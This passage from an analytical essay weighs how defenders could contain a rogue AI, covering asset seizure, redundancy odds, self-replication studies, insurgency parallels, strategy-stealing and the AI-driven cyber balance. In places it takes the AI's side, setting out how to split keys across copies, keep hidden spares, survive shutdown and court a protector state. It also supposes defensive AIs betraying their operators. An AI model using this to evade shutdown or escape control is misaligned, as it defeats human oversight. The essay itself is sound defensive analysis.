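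In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. US agents recovered about 94,000 of them, then worth $3.6 billion, in February 2022 after decrypting a file of keys in the hacker's online storage account. In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it held 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which it linked to Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group accused of running scam compounds. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

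The department did not explain how it obtained the keys to Chen's coins. A Chinese cybersecurity agency suggested that American state hackers had taken the coins in 2020. If so, the largest seizure on record depended on hacking as well as legal action, and defenders who were worse at hacking than an AI might be unable to seize its assets the same way.

Large seizures also make the method look more reliable than it is, because they don't include the money that investigators never recovered. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of the money had been frozen and that investigators had lost track of about 28%.

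An AI that holds cryptocurrency would face a difficult choice about where to keep its keys. If every copy of the AI can spend the money, defenders can take it all by capturing one copy, but if only one copy has the key, the AI loses its money when it loses that copy. It could require any three of five copies to approve each payment, so that defenders would have to capture three copies to take the money or disable three to block it. Defenders can also wait for the AI to exchange the coins or use them to rent servers, since an exchange can freeze what it receives.

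### Surviving and staying in control

An AI that only has to survive needs just one working copy, so defenders must reach every copy. If it also has to keep an operation running, it must protect everything the operation can't run without. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off one component may not stop the process it belongs to. But the process will stop if it can't run without that component.

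By the one-breach formula, an AI with ten assets and the same budget as the defenders has a 95% chance of keeping at least one asset if it needs only one, and a 5% chance of keeping all ten if it needs them all.

Redundancy, which means having spares, moves the AI from the second situation towards the first. Paarporn and Marden explain that the formulas for needing one item and needing every item can serve as building blocks for cases in between. If the AI needs *n* kinds of asset and has *m* of each, its chance is the ordinary Lotto result with its own budget multiplied by *m* and the defenders' budget multiplied by *n*. For ten assets and equal budgets, that gives:

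| The AI's ten assets | What defenders must take to stop it | AI's chance of keeping going |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds, one of each | Any one asset | 5% |
| Five kinds, two of each | Both assets of one kind | 20% |
| Two kinds, five of each | All five assets of one kind | 80% |
| One kind, ten of it | All ten assets | 95% |

Spares help much less when the AI needs many different kinds of asset. With ten kinds and two of each, its chance is 10%. It would need ten of each, or 100 assets in all, to reach 50%. An AI could easily make ten copies of its software, but building ten chip factories would take years and a lot of outside help. Spares that share a weakness, such as ten companies with accounts at the same bank, may count as one.

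The 5% figure is too low if the AI can replace what it loses. Losing a bank account wouldn't stop an operation that could run for a month without one and open another within a week. The 95% figure may also be too low, because the formula assumes both sides know where all ten items are, and defenders might not know about some of the copies.

### Finding the last copy

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), an early analysis of what dispersed copies could do, considered future AI agents that earn or steal money, obtain computers, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to their multiplying on a large scale. UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were good at obtaining computing power but still struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

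That gap has since narrowed. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that freely available models could break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of themselves, which could then do the same to another server. The researchers conclude that "every copy must be disabled". But they had built the servers to be easy to break into, with none of the usual defences, and told the models where to find them. Suitable targets also need powerful graphics chips, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

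Copying a large model also attracts attention. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, says sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could look for large transfers and unusual chip use, but point out that both are routine at companies that work with AI. They also note that a new copy takes an hour at most, while the typical organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder.

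In October 2026, Anthropic described experiments that worked around the shortage of powerful machines by combining cheap internet-connected devices to run AI models, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and says there would be no central point to shut off. However, the experiments used a simplified network and didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, and some steps could take days on such weak hardware. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw signs of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*.

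An AI spread over cheap devices may also have less redundancy than it seems. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, objects that Anthropic's system split models into pieces on different devices instead of putting a full copy on each. If a model needs 20 devices at once and each is offline 2% of the time, the model runs only 67% of the time. With two devices for each piece, it runs 99% of the time, assuming the devices fail independently. But defenders could make many of them fail together. Anthropic suggests that internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites. Engadget says this worked well against Mirai, an earlier botnet.

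A model small enough to hide on a few televisions would probably be much less capable than the best ones, which need expensive hardware. If so, an AI has to give up some ability in order to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026), however, considers advanced models small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a group of unmonitored computers. It says that proving nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult.

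A copy of the AI could survive an apparently successful shutdown and stay quiet until people turned their systems back on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but that people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had been close to existential. Defenders may therefore have to accept that they can't rule out a surviving copy, and concentrate on keeping it from gaining control.

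### Insurgents who came into the open

Insurgents face a similar choice between hiding and ruling. By late 1950, Vo Nguyen Giap, the Viet Minh commander against France, had driven French garrisons from the Chinese border and opened a supply route. In January 1951 he sent large regular units into the open country near Hanoi, where French artillery and aircraft could hit them. By French estimates, about 6,000 of his soldiers died in the first battle, at Vinh Yen. Two more offensives that spring also failed.

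Giap could recover from these defeats because his army still had its bases in the hills. In 1954, with more Chinese weapons and in mountains that suited him better, he captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. He needed a regular army to win that battle, even though acquiring one had exposed him to defeat in 1951. An AI that risked some of its assets too early might recover similarly if it kept enough of them hidden.

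The Islamic State shows the difference between survival and control more clearly. In June 2010 the American commander in Iraq said his forces and their Iraqi partners had killed or captured 34 of the top 42 leaders of its predecessor. The group survived underground, and in 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. At its height, it ruled nearly 8 million people, according to the coalition that fought it.

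Territory brought the Islamic State taxes, oil, captured weapons and recruits. It also gave the US-led coalition fixed targets. Coalition aircraft bombed buildings where the group stored cash, as well as oil tanker trucks. The group lost Mosul in 2017 and its last village in March 2019, but in 2023 United Nations monitors still estimated that it had 5,000 to 7,000 members in Iraq and Syria.

Holding territory made the Islamic State easier to find, but defeating it still took nearly five years, even though the coalition had complete control of the air, and the battle for Mosul alone killed thousands of civilians. These two cases were also hand-picked. The Chinese Communists and the Taliban took territory too, and they went on to rule their countries.

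### What assets can buy

Assets can also protect their owner. Money pays for guards, lawyers and lobbyists. A company can challenge a seizure in court, and its employees and customers have reasons to support it. An AI that shared its profits with a government might gain a safe haven, and perhaps legal recognition. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that shutting down an AI built into the power grid or the financial system might cause too much disruption.

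Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, another Syrian armed group, got more protection from its territory than the Islamic State did. It ruled much of Idlib province from 2017, collecting taxes and training an army, while Turkish troops nearby helped discourage a government attack. In December 2024 it overthrew the Syrian government. The United States removed the group from its list of foreign terrorist organisations in July 2025, and its leader spoke at the United Nations that September as Syria's president. Unlike the Islamic State, it cut its ties to global jihadist networks and avoided fighting every foreign power at once, so a neighbouring state could prefer it to the alternatives.

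An AI could follow this example by appearing moderate and making itself useful to one powerful country. This strategy requires skill at persuasion and long-term planning, which an AI that was superhuman only at hacking might lack. Its protector would also gain power over it. A government that supplied the AI's electricity could demand obedience or trade it away to a rival.

The AI might do better to own very little. If it ran on ordinary rented servers and the public power grid, defenders could attack its supplies only by damaging things they needed themselves. But it would then depend on people to maintain the equipment, and those people could stop doing so.

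### When growth adds more strength than exposure

The idea of a culminating point, at which an attack runs out of strength, comes from *On War* by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought for Russia against Napoleon in 1812. An advancing army gains supplies from what it conquers and deprives the enemy of them, but it must leave troops to guard what it has taken and move further from its own supplies. Other countries may also come to the defender's aid. Napoleon invaded Russia with more than 400,000 soldiers and reached Moscow with about 100,000.

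The one-breach formula expresses part of this trade-off. If an AI has a budget of *X*, the defenders have *Y*, and the AI has *n* assets that it can't do without, its chance of keeping them all rises and falls with

*X* / (*n* × *Y*)

If the AI depends on ten assets, depending on an eleventh improves its chances only if its budget grows by more than 10%. If the acquisition alarms other countries and the defenders' budget grows by 20%, the AI's budget has to grow by more than 32%.

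An asset the AI doesn't need doesn't increase *n*. Extra stolen money or spare servers therefore add strength with little exposure, unless they reveal the AI or provoke a stronger response. The AI's exposure would grow much more if it tried to do without human society, because it would need its own electricity, repairs and chips all at once. The first chip factory it depended on would be a particularly good target, because the AI would have no other factory to fall back on.

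## Do defenders with AI of their own still need to change the domain?

The hypothetical AI leads the defenders by 9 to 5 in hacking. If the defenders used their own AI systems to raise their score to 8, the lead would shrink to 1, and they might be able to stop the attack on the networks where it began. They would still do better in physical operations, where they lead by 3. But shutting down data centres and freezing accounts also causes harm, and defenders who were nearly as good at hacking as the AI could use these measures less.

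### Copying the rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a general reason to think that defenders with comparable AI could keep what they have. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one with goals people don't share) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is useful for many different goals, and "stealing" a strategy means copying it. If the assumption holds and people control 99% of the world's resources, they can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

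The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does, not on who the player is. Suppose an AI controls 20 of 100 players and the defenders control the other 80. The defenders divide into four groups of 20, each choosing its actions at random with the same probabilities as the AI. All five groups then play the same strategy, so by symmetry each can expect a fifth of the total, and the defenders can expect 80%.

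For any whole number *k* above 1, a side with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total. The four groups don't have to coordinate, which is useful because a small group can probably spy on a large alliance more easily than the alliance can spy on it.

The guarantee is weaker when the numbers don't divide evenly. A side with three of five players is sure of only half the total. Suppose five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays 1 into a pot that the smaller group shares. Two allies who pick different colours will beat the other three, even if the three see their choices first. The three do best by splitting too, and they still lose 0.5 between them. In other games, a majority gets much more than its share. If only players who choose the most popular of 100 actions receive anything, a majority that secretly agrees on one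 at random can expect at least 99% of the total.

The same expected share can also involve different risks. Expecting 99% of the influence could mean keeping 99% for certain, or having a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing everything.

### Why copying might fail

Christiano discusses several ways the assumption could be false. The most important is that people may not manage to build AI that is both as capable as the unaligned one and willing to do what they want. The unaligned AI would then be better at thinking, and people couldn't copy that advantage. An AI might also threaten to kill people, and if it was less fragile than they are, they couldn't threaten it in the same way. People spend resources on present enjoyment, while an AI might save everything for later, though Christiano thinks this would give it only a one-time advantage. In the comments he adds that some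 people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

Another researcher, Wei Dai, replied that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that respected its users' mistakes would also do worse than one that ignored them, and an unaligned AI could take advantage of those mistakes.

Another problem is that attack and defence aren't symmetric. If an AI releases a pathogen, releasing another one doesn't help the defenders. They can search for software flaws as the AI does, but they then have to repair the software before the AI breaks in. Defenders with comparable AI therefore have similar skill in the attacking AI's best domain, but they aren't guaranteed similar results. otto.barten and Martin likewise conclude that a world with many AIs might face an existential threat even if researchers solved alignment.

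### Does AI help hackers or their targets?

Computer security is a good place to test these ideas because both sides already use AI. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a policy brief from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then examined 44 ways AI could change that balance. Lohn says there is no single answer to which side AI will favour.

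The answer may depend on the target. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, argues that automation helps defenders more as the stakes rise, because organisations with more to lose tend to have larger networks, which produce more data for defensive AI to learn from. If so, a large bank might be able to defend its network against an AI while a small clinic or parts supplier could not. An AI could then gather money and computers from thousands of small victims before attacking well-defended targets.

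In a 2025 report for CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, Caleb Withers found that AI had so far mostly helped defenders, by letting them scale up their responses to new threats, but warned that more autonomous systems could tip the balance towards attackers.

### Who gets the best model first

Defenders could stay ahead if they got each new model before attackers did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long such a lead would last. It compares the strongest closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

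AISI says this may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that open-weight models may not soon repeat the jump in ability that the best closed models made in April 2026. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports that warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in that test Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

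AI companies have used this gap to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar programme with two levels of access. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the specialised model at the higher level completed 95% and the general model at the lower level completed 2%. The general model does help with ordinary work such as reviewing code and checking repairs. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that these limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use unrestricted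 open-weight models.

The head start is less useful against a rogue AI than against human criminals. Criminals may have to wait for an open-weight model, but an AI that escaped from its developer could be newer than anything defenders elsewhere were using. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have bought the internal prototype behind most of the attack on it. To give defenders a head start against an escape, a developer would have to let them use a model to repair their software before it ran the model as an agent, even internally.

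### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The early results at finding flaws are impressive. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, its agents validated and wrote repairs for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

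Repairs have been much slower, except where one organisation controls the software.

| Where AI looked for flaws | Flaws | Repaired when counted |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox browser, with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by May | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source projects in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, by 25 October | 1,995 findings | 466 repairs accepted |
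| Linux kernel, ten days after OpenAI began sending reports | 948 | 61 |

The last two rows come from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*. The counts make repairs look somewhat slower than they are, because OpenAI had sent the Linux developers only the most critical cases and Anthropic expected many more repairs within its 90-day disclosure period. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Maintainers also have to deal with many bad reports. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

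Maintainers may be catching up. In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* also cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and October 2026, and that the number of flaws attackers exploited rose similarly.

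A flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shows how much of a head start a repair can use up. The organisation that maintains PHP had known about the flaw since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI began work on 30 July 2026 and found a way to exploit the flaw by 11 August. The repair came out on 21 October, 71 days later. With a four-month lead, website owners would have had about seven weeks to install it. Owners running PHP 8.1 or older won't get an official repair.

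AI can write repairs too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without breaking something else. Results were better when engineers were involved. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed its own work for Patch the Planet and found 21 new faults in more than 130 accepted changes. None of those faults weakened security.

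Even fast repairs may leave enough flaws for an attacker. Suppose a network has 20 usable flaws and defenders fix 18. If the attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each of the other two, it has a 75% chance of finding at least one. Defenders do better if their AI resembles the attacker's, because the attacker's AI would probably miss the same flaws. If its chance of finding each remaining flaw is only 10%, its chance of finding at least one falls to 19%. But a newer model may find flaws that both AIs would miss. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as an earlier Anthropic model had found two versions before.

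### Can defenders trust their own AI?

An AI that protects a network needs broad access to it, so it could do great damage if it helped the attacker. Suppose an attack would succeed 40% of the time without a defensive AI and 10% of the time with a loyal one. If there is a 5% chance that the defensive AI would help the attacker, and the attack would then certainly succeed, its overall chance of success is 14.5%. The defenders are still much better off using the AI, and would be worse off only if the chance of it helping the attacker were above a third.

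The chance of betrayal could be much higher if both AIs came from the same developer or were copies of the same model. Once one copy has turned against people, the others are less trustworthy than they seemed. If the chance of betrayal were 50%, the risk would be 55%, and the defenders would do better to switch their own AI off. A flaw in the defensive AI that the attacker could exploit would have a similar effect, even if the two AIs had different aims.

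The Vanguard USA reports that models from OpenAI's 5.6 family took part in the summer's break-ins. By August, OpenAI was offering defenders models from the same family, and it acknowledged then that running models with reduced safeguards carries risks from misuse or misalignment. It has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and reports that the model is much better at keeping to its assigned targets.

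Defenders could use models from several developers and let their AI propose repairs but not install them. Human reviewers might then catch sabotage and ordinary mistakes, but they would slow the defence down. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even well-behaved AIs might fail to protect the world because people wouldn't trust them enough. This worry is stronger for RAND's proposed hunter/killer AI, which would need enough independence to pursue a rogue AI by itself.

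### Matching the AI, moving the conflict, or both

Suppose a hospital faces one serious attack a year. Disconnecting its network stops the attack but costs 20 in disrupted care. A defensive AI costs 1 a year and stops nine attacks out of ten. The expected yearly cost depends on how much harm a successful attack would do:

| Response | Harm of 10 | Harm of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect during every attack | 20 | 20 |
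| Rely on the defensive AI alone | 2 | 21 |
| Use the defensive AI, and disconnect if it fails | 3 | 3 |

With these invented numbers, matching the attacker is enough when the hospital can easily undo the damage. When a successful attack would do more harm than disconnecting, the hospital should also be prepared to disconnect. This assumes that its staff notice when the defensive AI has failed and can still disconnect in time. An attempt to take over a country would belong in the right-hand column, with a much larger number.

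Matching is easiest where one organisation controls the software and can install repairs itself, as a browser maker can. It is a poor choice for old equipment that nobody will repair, or against an AI well ahead of any model the defenders can use. In those cases, the defenders would have to disconnect the equipment or find some other way to move the conflict to another domain.

Each of the two responses can also give the other more time. A defensive AI that can't beat the attacker might delay it until engineers reach a power switch, and disconnecting a system protects it while programmers repair it. Exame reported that some websites went offline as a precaution in October 2026 after flaws were discovered.
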